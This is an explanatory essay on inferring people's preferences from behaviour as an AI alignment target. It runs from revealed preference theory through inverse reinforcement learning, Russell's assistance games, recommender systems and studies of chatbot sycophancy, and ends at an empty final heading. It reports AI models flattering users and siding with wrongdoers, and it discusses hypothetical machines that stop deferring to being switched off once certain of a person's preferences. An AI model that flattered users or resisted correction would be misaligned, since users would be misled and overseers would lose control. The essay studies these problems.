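# Revealed preferences as a target for AI alignment, and the objections to them

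## What does it mean to build an AI's objective from revealed preferences?

A revealed preference is a ranking of options that an observer infers from what a person chooses. Economists have used the idea since the 1930s to study consumers without asking them anything. It later spread to artificial intelligence, where a system acting on someone's behalf needs some representation of what that person wants. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act according to human wishes or values, one family of proposals is to infer people's preferences from what they do and make satisfying those preferences the AI's objective.

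A proposal to build an AI's objective from revealed preferences combines two claims. The first is that what people do is good evidence of what they want. The second is that the preferences revealed by their behaviour should be the alignment target, meaning what the AI system is supposed to satisfy or comply with. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second. For example, a doctor can learn a lot about a patient from what the patient eats without recommending that the patient keep eating it.

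### Samuelson's shopper

Before 1938, economists explained purchases by utility, a quantity of satisfaction that people supposedly maximise and that nobody could measure. That year, Paul Samuelson proposed starting from the purchases instead. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another, they have revealed a preference for the first over the second. Samuelson added a consistency condition, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference, under which someone who buys A when B is affordable never buys B when A is affordable.

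Take a shop that sells only apples and oranges, and two bundles.

| Prices | 4 apples, 2 oranges | 2 apples, 3 oranges |
|---|---|---|
| Apples 1, oranges 2 | costs 8 | costs 8 |
| Apples 2, oranges 1 | costs 10 | costs 7 |

At the first set of prices, the shopper spends 8 on four apples and two oranges. Two apples and three oranges would have cost the same, so the shopper has revealed a preference for the apple-heavy bundle. Then the prices swap, and the shopper spends 7 on the orange-heavy bundle. The two choices are consistent, because the apple-heavy bundle now costs 10, which is over budget, so the second purchase doesn't show how the shopper ranks the two. If the shopper had instead bought the orange-heavy bundle first and the apple-heavy one after the prices changed, both bundles would have been affordable both times, and no fixed ranking of the two would fit both choices.

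A stronger version of the condition also rules out longer loops, in which someone reveals a preference for A over B, B over C and C over A. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a shopper maximising some utility function could have produced a finite record of purchases if and only if the record contains no contradictory loops. This brought utility back into the theory as something economists construct from the data.

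Even when applied to shopping, the test assumes that tastes stay the same from one purchase to the next, so a shopper who fails it may have made a mistake or may have stopped liking oranges. It also assumes that the observer knows what the options were, which is easy with two bundles but hard in a real shop, where the list of things a customer passed over has no obvious end.

Economists have also never fully agreed on what "preference" means here. On one reading, a preference is just a summary of choices, so "the shopper prefers apples" means only that the shopper takes apples when both are on offer. On the other, a preference is a mental state that causes choices together with beliefs, attention and habit, and the choices are evidence of it. Critics of the summary reading, including Amartya Sen, have objected since the 1970s that it is circular, because a preference that is nothing but a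 choice cannot explain the choice.

Whether preferences are patterns of choice or mental states matters little for predicting the demand for oranges, but it matters a great deal for an AI that will act on what it infers. If preferences are just patterns of choice, then a person's choices are both the AI's evidence and the thing it is trying to learn, so an AI that has learned the pattern can't be wrong about the person's preferences. But if preferences are mental states, an AI can predict every choice a person makes and still misjudge what the person wants.

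### From choices to a reward function

Revealed preferences entered AI partly through a discussion of how to make a simulated insect move like a real one. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was working on the question with two colleagues in early 1997. Reinforcement learning was the obvious method, but it trains a system by giving it numerical rewards, and nobody knew what reward a cockroach's gait maximises. *Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019) recounts how he realised that they needed to solve the reverse problem, which was to infer the reward from behaviour they already had. He called this task inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Tom Sargent had pioneered a similar method in economics in the late 1970s, called structural estimation of Markov decision processes.

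IRL looks for a reward function, a rule that gives each state or action a number. In Bayesian IRL, the observer starts with a set of candidate reward functions, assigns each a probability, and works out how a person with each one would act in a given situation. After seeing what the person does, the observer raises the probability of the candidates that made this action likely and lowers the others. After enough observations, one candidate or a cluster of similar ones becomes much more probable than the rest. It can be used to predict the person's behaviour in new situations, and a machine can adopt it as a goal. Russell illustrates IRL with Pieter Abbeel's work on model helicopters. Copying an expert pilot's control movements works badly because conditions never repeat exactly. Abbeel's algorithm inferred the path the pilot was trying to fly, and then flew it better than the pilot.

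All this needs a rule that connects rewards to actions. Strict maximisation is too brittle, since a single slip by the person would reduce the probability of the true reward function to zero. Researchers therefore usually assume noisily rational choice, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which better options are chosen more often but not always. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a critical survey of the field, give the rule as

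P(c) ∝ exp(βU(c))

Here P(c) is the probability of choosing option c, and U(c) is its utility, or its expected utility when the outcome is uncertain. The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. If two options differ in utility by 1, the person picks the better one 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1, and 99% at β = 5. Because β multiplies the gap in utility, mistakes that lose a lot of utility are rarer than mistakes that lose a little.

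Russell illustrates IRL with a robot, Robbie, that is trying to learn whether a woman named Harriet likes aisle seats. The airline gives her a window seat, and she doesn't bother to check the seat map for an aisle seat. Russell gives no numbers, but Robbie might start with three equally likely candidates: Harriet prefers the aisle by 1 unit of utility, is indifferent, or prefers the window by 1. If Robbie assumes β = 1, she would keep the window seat with probability 27%, 50% or 73% respectively, and seeing her keep it moves the three candidates from a third each to 18%, 33% and 49%. If Robbie assumes β = 5, the same observation moves them to less than 1%, 33% and 66%. Robbie's conclusion therefore depends on how rational he assumes Harriet is. Real mistakes are often systematic in ways that no value of β captures.

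Recommender systems, which pick the posts, videos or products in a feed, treat a click as evidence of what a user prefers among the items on the screen, much as revealed preference theory treats a purchase as evidence of what a buyer prefers among the goods they can afford. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that many papers in the field take the task to be showing users the items they are most likely to engage with, presuming that users find these items the most rewarding.

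Developers of chatbots use different data but the same mathematics. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater compares two answers to the same prompt and indicates the better one. This is a stated preference, meaning one that a person gives when asked. Developers assume that the rater picks answer A over answer B with probability exp(βr(A)) / [exp(βr(A)) + exp(βr(B))], where r is an unknown reward function. They fit the r that makes the ratings most likely, then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well on it. Aaron Roth's *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, a graduate course at the University of Pennsylvania in autumn 2026, covers RLHF alongside the interactive versions of IRL that Russell's group developed.

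### Why start from behaviour?

The main reason to build an AI's objective from revealed preferences is that people cannot write their objectives down. In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, a person specifies an objective and a machine optimises it. His essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* argues that this is very unlikely to work outside the laboratory, because any objective that a person writes will leave something out. His book gives the example of a household robot that has hungry children to feed and an empty refrigerator. The robot knows the family cat's nutritional value but not its sentimental value, so it may cook the cat. Nobody would think to mention the cat when specifying the robot's objective, but the robot could learn how much the family values it by watching them for a week.

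Evidence of behaviour is also plentiful. Besides what cameras and keyboards record, Russell points to books, films and broadcasts, which are almost entirely about what people do and how it upsets others. Even Sumerian records of copper traded for barley contain some information about human preferences. The arrangement of a living room does too, since people put vases in the middle of tables to keep them from falling off.

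Economists have long argued that choices are better evidence of what people value than statements are, because choosing usually means giving something up. Saying that one values exercise takes almost no effort, while a gym membership costs money and going to the gym takes an evening. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) add that people often don't state what they really want, so stated preferences explain behaviour poorly. They don't think revealed preferences are sufficient either, since irrelevant changes in how options are presented can alter what people choose. Choices are also weaker evidence when they require little sacrifice, as with a click, which takes almost as little effort as stating a preference.

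The last argument is moral. If an AI does not defer to a person's own choices, it has to follow somebody else's idea of what is good for that person, quite possibly its developer's. Russell appeals to the economist John Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy. Harsanyi held that in deciding what is good for an individual, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences." Russell adds that AI researchers have no business deciding what people's preferences should be.

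These arguments do not all support the same conclusion. Three of them are reasons to use behaviour as evidence: objectives are hard to write down, behaviour is plentiful, and people can say things without having to act on them. They don't settle what the AI should do with what it learns. Only the worry about paternalism bears on the target, and it supports deferring to a person's preferences. It supports deferring to their choices only if choices and preferences are the same thing, and Harsanyi did not think they were. He allowed that short-term desires can contradict a person's "deeper preferences", and he excluded preferences for others to suffer.

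### Russell's version

*Human Compatible* sets out three principles for designing AI systems. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible. It starts out uncertain about what those preferences are, and human behaviour is the "ultimate source of information" about them.

Preferences are the target, and behaviour is a source of information about them. Readers easily confuse the two. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, one reader's online summary of Russell's book, defines a preference as whatever a person would choose from a set of options. For Russell, a person's preferences are the ranking they would give after watching two films, each showing in full a future life they might lead. Everyday choices don't meet this standard, because the options are only partly described and nobody can work out all their consequences. A school-leaver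 choosing between "librarian" and "coal miner" does not know how either life would go. Russell writes that such choices give indirect evidence of preferences but "are not constitutive" of them. Russell's definition is close to what philosophers call an informed preference, which is what a person would prefer with better information and more reflection.

He still ties preferences to choice, since he thinks a preference that made no difference to any choice, actual or hypothetical, would probably be meaningless. But he relies mostly on the hypothetical choice between two fully described lives, which nobody ever gets to make.

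The distinction has practical consequences in what Russell calls assistance games, originally named cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In ordinary IRL the human acts as though unobserved, whereas in an assistance game the human and the machine both act and share the objective of satisfying the human's preferences, which only the human knows.

His simplest case involves paperclips and staples. Harriet makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Robbie sees her choice and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 45¢ to Harriet and a staple 55¢. If she were alone, she would make two staples, worth $1.10. But if she does that with Robbie watching, he will make 90 staples, worth $49.50. If she makes one of each, worth $1.00, Robbie will take her to be nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, worth $50, so she gives up 10¢ on her own output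 to gain 50¢ on his. In the game's only equilibrium, she makes one of each whenever a paperclip is worth between 44.6¢ and 55.4¢ to her.

An observer who applied Samuelson's rule to Harriet's own output would wrongly conclude that she prefers one of each to two staples. Robbie infers her preference correctly because he accounts for how his watching affects her choice.

Uncertainty also gives Robbie a reason to let Harriet stop him. Suppose he is about to book her a hotel whose value to her could be anything from −40 to +60, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth +10 on average. If he first describes the plan and lets her switch him off, there is a 40% chance that she does, which is worth 0, and a 60% chance that she lets him proceed, which is worth +30 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = +18. The gain of 8 comes entirely from the information in her decision,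 so Robbie has less reason to defer when that information is less reliable. Russell accepts that a self-driving car should therefore not let a naughty two-year-old switch it off on the freeway.

Robbie also loses his reason to defer once he is certain of Harriet's preferences. This is harmless if he is right, but he will be wrong if he ruled out her true preferences at the start. For example, if he assumes that a paperclip is worth between 25¢ and 75¢ to Harriet when it is actually worth 12¢, he will end up certain that it is worth 25¢. Russell's remedy is never to rule out a logically possible preference, including preferences about things that nobody has thought to list. Russell admits that he knows of no working machine that does this.

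Russell mostly did not retreat from his position in an October 2026 interview, despite The Information's headline, *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the interview, he said that building machines that know exactly what people want is unattainable, and he regretted having introduced the language of alignment in 2014. He also rejected the idea that alignment is a one-off process after which people can leave a system to run on its own. These views fit a design in which the machine stays uncertain and keeps learning.

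Russell makes larger concessions in the book itself, in a chapter on how real people differ from Harriet. His results mostly assume that the human is rational, which he thinks is probably a much worse assumption than an engineer's assumption that a beam is perfectly rigid. When the Go champion Lee Sedol lost to the program AlphaGo, he played at least one move that guaranteed his defeat. A machine that took the move at face value would conclude that he wanted to lose. To interpret it properly, the machine needs an account of how Lee's thinking falls short of his aims, and Russell calls producing such accounts "a very serious research problem" for several sciences. He also grants that people are often unsure of their own preferences and that a useful machine cannot avoid changing those preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and deny that preferences are the right target.

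Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who reviewed the book when it was new, agreed with much of it but thought that inferring preferences from behaviour was extremely hard to get completely right. He thought the inference might not have to be completely right if an uncertain machine lets people correct its errors as they come up, but it was not obvious to him that this would be enough.

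## Can an AI tell what people want when their choices contain mistakes?

Suppose that smoking a cigarette gives someone 6 units of value now and takes away 10 later by harming their health, while not smoking is worth 0. The cigarette leaves them 4 units worse off. But this person gives the future half the weight of the present, so when they choose, smoking feels worth 6 − 5 = +1. Under the noisily rational choice rule with β = 1, they smoke 73% of the time. An AI that assumes noisily rational choice will infer from the 73% that smoking is worth +1 to them, when its true value is −4, and may start buying them cigarettes as a result.

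Random slips average out over many observations, but this error goes the same way every time, so more observations only make the AI more confident in the +1. Changing β doesn't help either, because how often the person smokes determines only the product of β and the value. Since β is positive, the AI will conclude that anyone who smokes more often than not is better off smoking. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model can predict this person's behaviour well and still fail to identify what they value.

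To get the sign right, the AI has to know that the person underweights the future. Could it learn that from behaviour too?

### Any wish fits any behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that an AI can't do this without further assumptions. The paper treats behaviour as the result of a reward function and a planner, which is the process, including any biases, that turns the reward function into behaviour. The smoker's reward function is +6 now and −10 later, and the smoker's planner halves the value of anything in the future. The AI sees only the resulting behaviour, which many other pairs of reward function and planner would also produce, so it can't tell which pair is the smoker's.

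Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any behaviour under some planner. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the behaviour in question. An AI with no idea how rational someone is therefore can't rule out any account of what they want. Whatever it does on their behalf, some reward function it can't rule out makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

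When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simplicity doesn't help here, because three absurd explanations fit any behaviour and are about as simple as an explanation can be.

| Planner | Reward function | What an AI would do for the smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: behaves this way whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing in particular, since no outcome is better than another |
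| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Help them carry on exactly as they are, cigarettes included |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Stop them doing whatever they were about to do, whether that is smoking or eating breakfast |

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Running the planner on the reward function reproduces the behaviour, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour. The absurd pairs add only a few lines to it, such as "give 1 point for whatever this program does". A sensible account of the smoker must also specify how heavily they discount the future, and a sensible account of a whole person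 must specify the size of every other bias in every situation. For example, irrelevant numbers can change what people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore argue that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones, but they offer this as a conjecture because nobody has formally defined "sensible".

Their argument is stronger in a fourth case. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged and the complexity about the same. So an AI can't use simplicity to distinguish a smoker who loses 4 units of reward per cigarette from one who gains 4 and whose planner aims at the worst outcome. An AI that believed the second account would supply more cigarettes.

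More observation doesn't help, because the argument holds even if the AI knows what the person would do in every possible situation. This problem is therefore worse than an ambiguity that IRL researchers already knew about. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even a perfectly rational person's behaviour fits a family of reward functions, however rich the data. But those reward functions all make the same behaviour optimal, and watching the person in other environments can narrow them down.

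An AI therefore needs assumptions about human rationality that it cannot learn from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and compare the problem to David Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is". They have not ruled out that an AI with such assumptions could infer what people want. People constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and these judgments often agree, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

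IRL can also work well where the rationality assumption is roughly true. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application of IRL. Researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Drivers choose routes often, mostly want to arrive soon, and find out the same day if they chose badly, whereas smokers may not find out for decades.

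### Telling the AI about known biases

The most direct remedy is to build the bias into the model. Evans and colleagues did this with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k sets how impatient the person is. With k = 1, someone takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. On day 30, they change their mind and take the $100.

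Such reversals are useful evidence. If the smoker is asked in the evening whether they want a cigarette tomorrow, both the pleasure and the harm lie in the future, so the cigarette feels worth 3 − 5 = −2 and they say yes only 12% of the time. An AI that knows β and the half weight can use both choices to work out the pleasure, a, and the later harm, b. The cigarette in front of the smoker gives a − b/2 = 1, and tomorrow's gives a/2 − b/2 = −2. Solving these gives a = 6 and b = 10, so the AI recovers the true value, a − b = −4.

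Evans and colleagues tried a harder case, in which a simulated walker ate at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model that ignores temptation infers that the walker prefers doughnuts. Their model allowed for temptation, so it gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café. Temptation was also the most common explanation when they asked 120 people about a similar walk, although these people had already seen evidence that the walker liked the café.

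False beliefs need the same treatment. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel, warns that when a model leaves out people's beliefs and constraints, the learned reward function can include their effects. For example, a commuter who doesn't take a new train line because she has never heard of it will appear to dislike trains.

The AI also has to identify the right bias. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, imagine a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, wrongly expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An AI that blamed hyperbolic discounting instead of this misjudgment might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that they can write it again.

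Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much such errors matter. They simulated people who were shortsighted, overoptimistic or biased in other ways, because a real person's reward function is unknown, so inferences about it can't be checked. Treating a biased person as noisily rational was sometimes worse than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the initial guess. Assuming the right kind of bias, even at the wrong strength, did better than assuming noisy rationality. Biased behaviour can be more informative than rational behaviour if the AI models the bias correctly. In one driving simulation, a far-sighted driver merged in the same way whether or not they liked speed, while a shortsighted driver who liked speed started to overtake.

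### How wrong can the model be?

Even an AI that assumes the right kind of bias will get its size slightly wrong. Suppose it knows that the cigarette's pleasure is worth 6 and sees the smoker act as though smoking were worth a net +1. The discounted cost must be 5, so the full cost is 5 divided by the weight the smoker gives the future. If the AI assumes a weight of 0.6 instead of the correct 0.5, it infers a cost of 8.3 instead of 10 and still concludes that smoking is a bad idea. It would wrongly conclude that smoking is worthwhile only if it assumed a weight above 0.83.

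This tolerance does not hold in general. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that an arbitrarily small error in the discount rate can make the inferred reward function almost unrelated to the true one. Small errors about what actions lead to can do the same, though errors in β do no harm. The discount rate matters this much because rewards at different steps can cancel out at one rate but not at another. Suppose a bonus of 1,000 at one step is followed by a penalty of 1,111 at the next. Someone who multiplies rewards by 0.9 for each step of delay is almost indifferent to the package, because 0.9 × 1,111 is about 1,000. For someone who multiplies by 0.91, the package is worth about −11, which is larger in size than the 4 at stake in a cigarette. An AI that assumes the wrong rate can therefore overlook something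 that matters to the person, or infer that something matters when it doesn't.

These are worst-case results, and perhaps nobody's wants contain huge sums that cancel. Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out such reward functions might avoid the problem, as long as this doesn't also rule out the true one. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) were more hopeful. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, they found assumptions under which the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the human, and they checked their analysis on control tasks with simulated and human data. Skalse and Abate object that one assumption, that a single reward function fits the data best, is usually false. Better models of people would help if Hong and colleagues' assumptions hold for the wants an AI is trying to learn, but success on control tasks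 is weak evidence that they hold for smoking.

### Learning the biases from data

Psychologists have probably not found every bias, so Shah and colleagues tried to have an AI learn the planner. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they had to add assumptions. They assumed that people plan in the same way across similar tasks, and that either people are close to optimal or the AI already knows what they want in some of the tasks.

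They tested this on simulated people moving around grids with rewards and penalties, and measured how much of the available reward an AI could collect by pursuing what it had inferred. On average, the AI collected 67% of the maximum when it assumed perfect rationality and 80% when it assumed noisy rationality. When it learned the planner instead, it collected 86% if it started from near-optimal planning and 90% if it knew some of the rewards. But the neural network that stood in for the planner was only approximate, which reduced the reward. When the simulated people really were optimal, the AI collected 98% with an exact planning model and about 87% with the learned ones.

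When Shah and colleagues dropped the near-optimal starting point, the yield fell to 2.6%. Yet this version predicted the simulated people's actions better than any other. In new grids, it correctly predicted 72% of the actions of the optimal simulated people, compared with 64% for the next best method. It had found a planner and a reward function that together fitted the behaviour, but the reward function was useless. Developers usually judge a model by how well it predicts new data, and here they would have chosen one of the two worst methods.

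An AI could also run experiments instead of just watching. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, model a user who repeatedly chooses between options that succeed or fail. Suppose an option succeeds 30% of the time and the user mistakes half its failures for successes. To the user, it seems to succeed 65% of the time, so they behave exactly like an unbiased user whose option actually succeeds that often. An observer who sees only the choices can only guess which of the two users they are watching. In simulations of up to 800 choices, standard classifiers were right half the time.

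Experiments can expose confirmation bias, in which people discount failures more heavily the surer they already are. If the observer makes an option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user abandons it while a biased one keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 to 27 rounds were enough to tell them apart with high reliability. Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 forced failures far too disruptive for real use, and they would prohibit fabricated outcomes altogether. Nobody yet knows whether observation alone could reveal confirmation bias. The experiments work only because the observer knows in advance what form the bias might take. Armstrong and Mindermann's AI can predict how the person would respond to every experiment, but it still can't determine what they want.

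### Better assumptions and other evidence

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose resource rationality, which treats errors as the sensible use of limited thinking time. Someone who smokes after lunch out of habit, for example, saves the effort of deciding. This gives the AI a way to predict biases that nobody has listed. It also gives the AI a reason to put more weight on choices that people have thought about, so a resolution to quit counts for more than the cigarette after lunch. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this approach may avoid the theorem.

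It does rule out the anti-rational planner, because a sensible person wouldn't spend scarce thinking time on making things worse. But it doesn't rule out a greedy planner that wants exactly what it does, because such a planner makes no mistakes and hardly has to think. To exclude that one, the AI also needs assumptions about what people are likely to want. Armstrong and Mindermann had a different doubt, which was that many biases may have been sensible in the environments where humans evolved, but only for passing on genes, which is different from people's own goals.

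The smoker could also say that they want to quit. Researchers usually model statements as noisily rational choices too, and Chan and colleagues point out that people's reports of what they want may also be biased. The order of the questions can change what people say about their own values, and some smokers say they want to quit only because their doctor is listening. The theorem also applies to speech, since speech is behavior. Still, the assumption needed to interpret speech is easier to accept. Most people would believe someone who has calmly said for years that they want to stop, whereas inferring the same desire from their smoking requires a theory of discounting.

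Evidence about how people reason might also help reveal what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand against a confident Bob and decides to call his bet. She might call because her cards make her expect to win and she wants the money, or because Bob's confidence makes her expect to lose and she wants to flatter him. An observer who could read her reasoning would know which she wants, but would first have to know which processes in her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob.

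### Which choice was the mistake?

Economists have tried to correct choices for error without a full theory of the mind. In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed counting one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when both are available. When choices conflict, their method lets an economist discard those the person made while misunderstanding the options. In the evening, the smoker usually turns down a cigarette for the next day, but usually smokes it when the time comes, so the rule ranks neither option above the other unless an economist discards one set of choices. There is no obvious reason to discard either set, since the smoker may fully understand the options both times.

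Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected in 2016 to the wider practice of "purifying" preferences by stripping out mistakes. The practice assumes that each person contains a rational agent with consistent preferences, and that human psychology merely interferes with this agent's choices. They saw no good psychological evidence for such an agent. The two equations that recovered −4 rest on the same assumption, because they treat the 6 and the 10 as what the smoker really wants and the halving as an error. If the objection is right, there may be nothing in the smoker's psychology that makes the evening's refusal more genuine than the next day's cigarette. Anyone who programs an AI to treat the cigarette as the mistake is then deciding how the smoker ought to weigh the future.

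## What happens when a system optimises what people choose?

The smoker's AI only had to interpret choices, but a recommender system also uses people's past choices to select their next options. If it treats an impulse as a wish, it will offer more of whatever triggered the impulse, and people will keep choosing it.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a party. A guest absent-mindedly finishes a bowl of potato chips, and the host assumes the guest enjoyed them and refills the bowl. The guest eats those too, while wishing the host had put the bowl somewhere else. In the model based on this example, the people running the platform mean well, as the host does. They want their users to be as happy as possible, but they can't observe happiness, so they maximise the time users spend.

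### A well-meaning platform

In the model, a user scrolls through items one at a time. Four quantities determine how long they stay and how much they gain:

- v is the average value of an item to a user who is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could have done in that time.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the user is still interested.
- p is the probability that an item makes the user go on to the next one on impulse, interested or not.

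A visit has two phases. While users are interested, they gain v − W per item, and this lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. Then they have had enough, but they can't leave until an item fails to trigger the impulse. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of these costs them W, because they get nothing from it and could have been doing something else. Adding the two phases gives

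Expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Users know how their visits tend to go, so they stay away if the expected utility is negative. Suppose that W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.9, and that the platform gradually moves to content that is harder to put down.

| Pull of "one more item" (p) | Session length | Utility to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
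| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 10/11 | 20 | 0 |
| Above 10/11 | 0, because the user quits | 0 |

Someone who saw only session lengths would think every change was an improvement until users left. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, sessions are longest at the value of p where users gain nothing from visiting.

Longer sessions can also accompany higher utility. If the platform instead found content that held people's interest for longer, raising q from 0.9 to 0.95 with p at 0, sessions would again grow from 10 items to 20, but utility would also rise from 10 to 20. Session lengths are the same in both cases, so the platform can't use them to tell which has happened.

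The two effects often occur together, because content that is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 2 + 0.4p. Then session length and utility both rise from 10 to 11 as p goes from 0 to 0.5. As p increases further, sessions keep getting longer but utility falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.93 and sessions average about 24 items.

A charity that re-ranked people's feeds for their own good would make the same mistakes as a profit-seeking company if it measured only how long they stayed. But in the model, users' reflective preferences are taken to be their real ones and their impulses to be interference, an assumption that Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden rejected.

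### What Twitter's users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared engagement with stated preferences on Twitter (now X). In February 2023, they recruited 806 users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to engage with them, for example by replying or by lingering for two minutes. The users then answered questions about all the tweets, which were shown in random order.

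The algorithm's tweets expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents than the most recent tweets did, by 0.24 standard deviations (SD), a small effect by the usual conventions, and more anger, by 0.47 SD. When Milli and colleagues asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like these, the algorithm's selection scored slightly higher overall (+0.06 SD) but lower on political tweets (−0.18 SD). Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. Engagement was therefore weak evidence of what people said they wanted from tweets in general, and misleading when the tweets were political.

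When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's tweets by what the user said they wanted, the resulting feed was less angry and less partisan. This was mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. A version that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided this bias, but it added an aim that the users hadn't asked for. The re-ranking also had only about 20 tweets per user to work with, and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of them. Users might have welcomed civil tweets from their opponents if there had been more to choose from.

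Users also reported feeling worse about their political opponents after reading the political tweets the algorithm selected, but this reaction may not last. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved some Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds during the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and, on Facebook, saw less uncivil content. After three months, their political polarisation had not changed significantly.

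### When people approve of bad advice

Chatbot developers have tried optimising for people's considered approval, which might seem safer than optimising for clicks, since clicks take little thought. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too much. They tested 11 AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The community had decided that all of these posters had, but on average the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases.

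In one experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. People who got the endorsing chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and said they were more likely to come back for similar advice.

The experiment had no neutral chatbot, so the disapproving one may have caused part of the gap by making people doubt themselves. We also don't know who was in the right. Still, people who ask for advice about a quarrel usually want to find out if they were wrong, and a chatbot that always takes their side can't help them do that.

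In April 2025, users' approval helped persuade OpenAI to release a sycophantic model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A small group of users tried the new version and liked it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers felt it was slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users, then began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release. Its early assessment was that several changes had together caused the problem, and that the ratings had probably made it worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

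Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a similar pattern in conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They studied conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgments or personal decisions, for example by asking for word-for-word scripts for their romantic messages. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, which risked distorting the user's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations they analysed. But in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average.

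Ratings were below average when users showed signs, often regret, of having acted against their own values or judgment. For example, some had sent messages that Claude wrote and later felt that the words weren't their own. Ratings stayed above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, perhaps because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Ratings therefore seem to reflect harm only once people notice it. The data can't show how the same users would have rated a different answer, and people who leave ratings may not be typical.

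Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, the kind of reward function that developers fit to ratings in RLHF. It was meant to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, picking the answers it scored highest didn't much change how common such answers were. Training on ratings doesn't necessarily reproduce users' momentary approval, but in this case it didn't correct for that approval.

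### Changing the chooser

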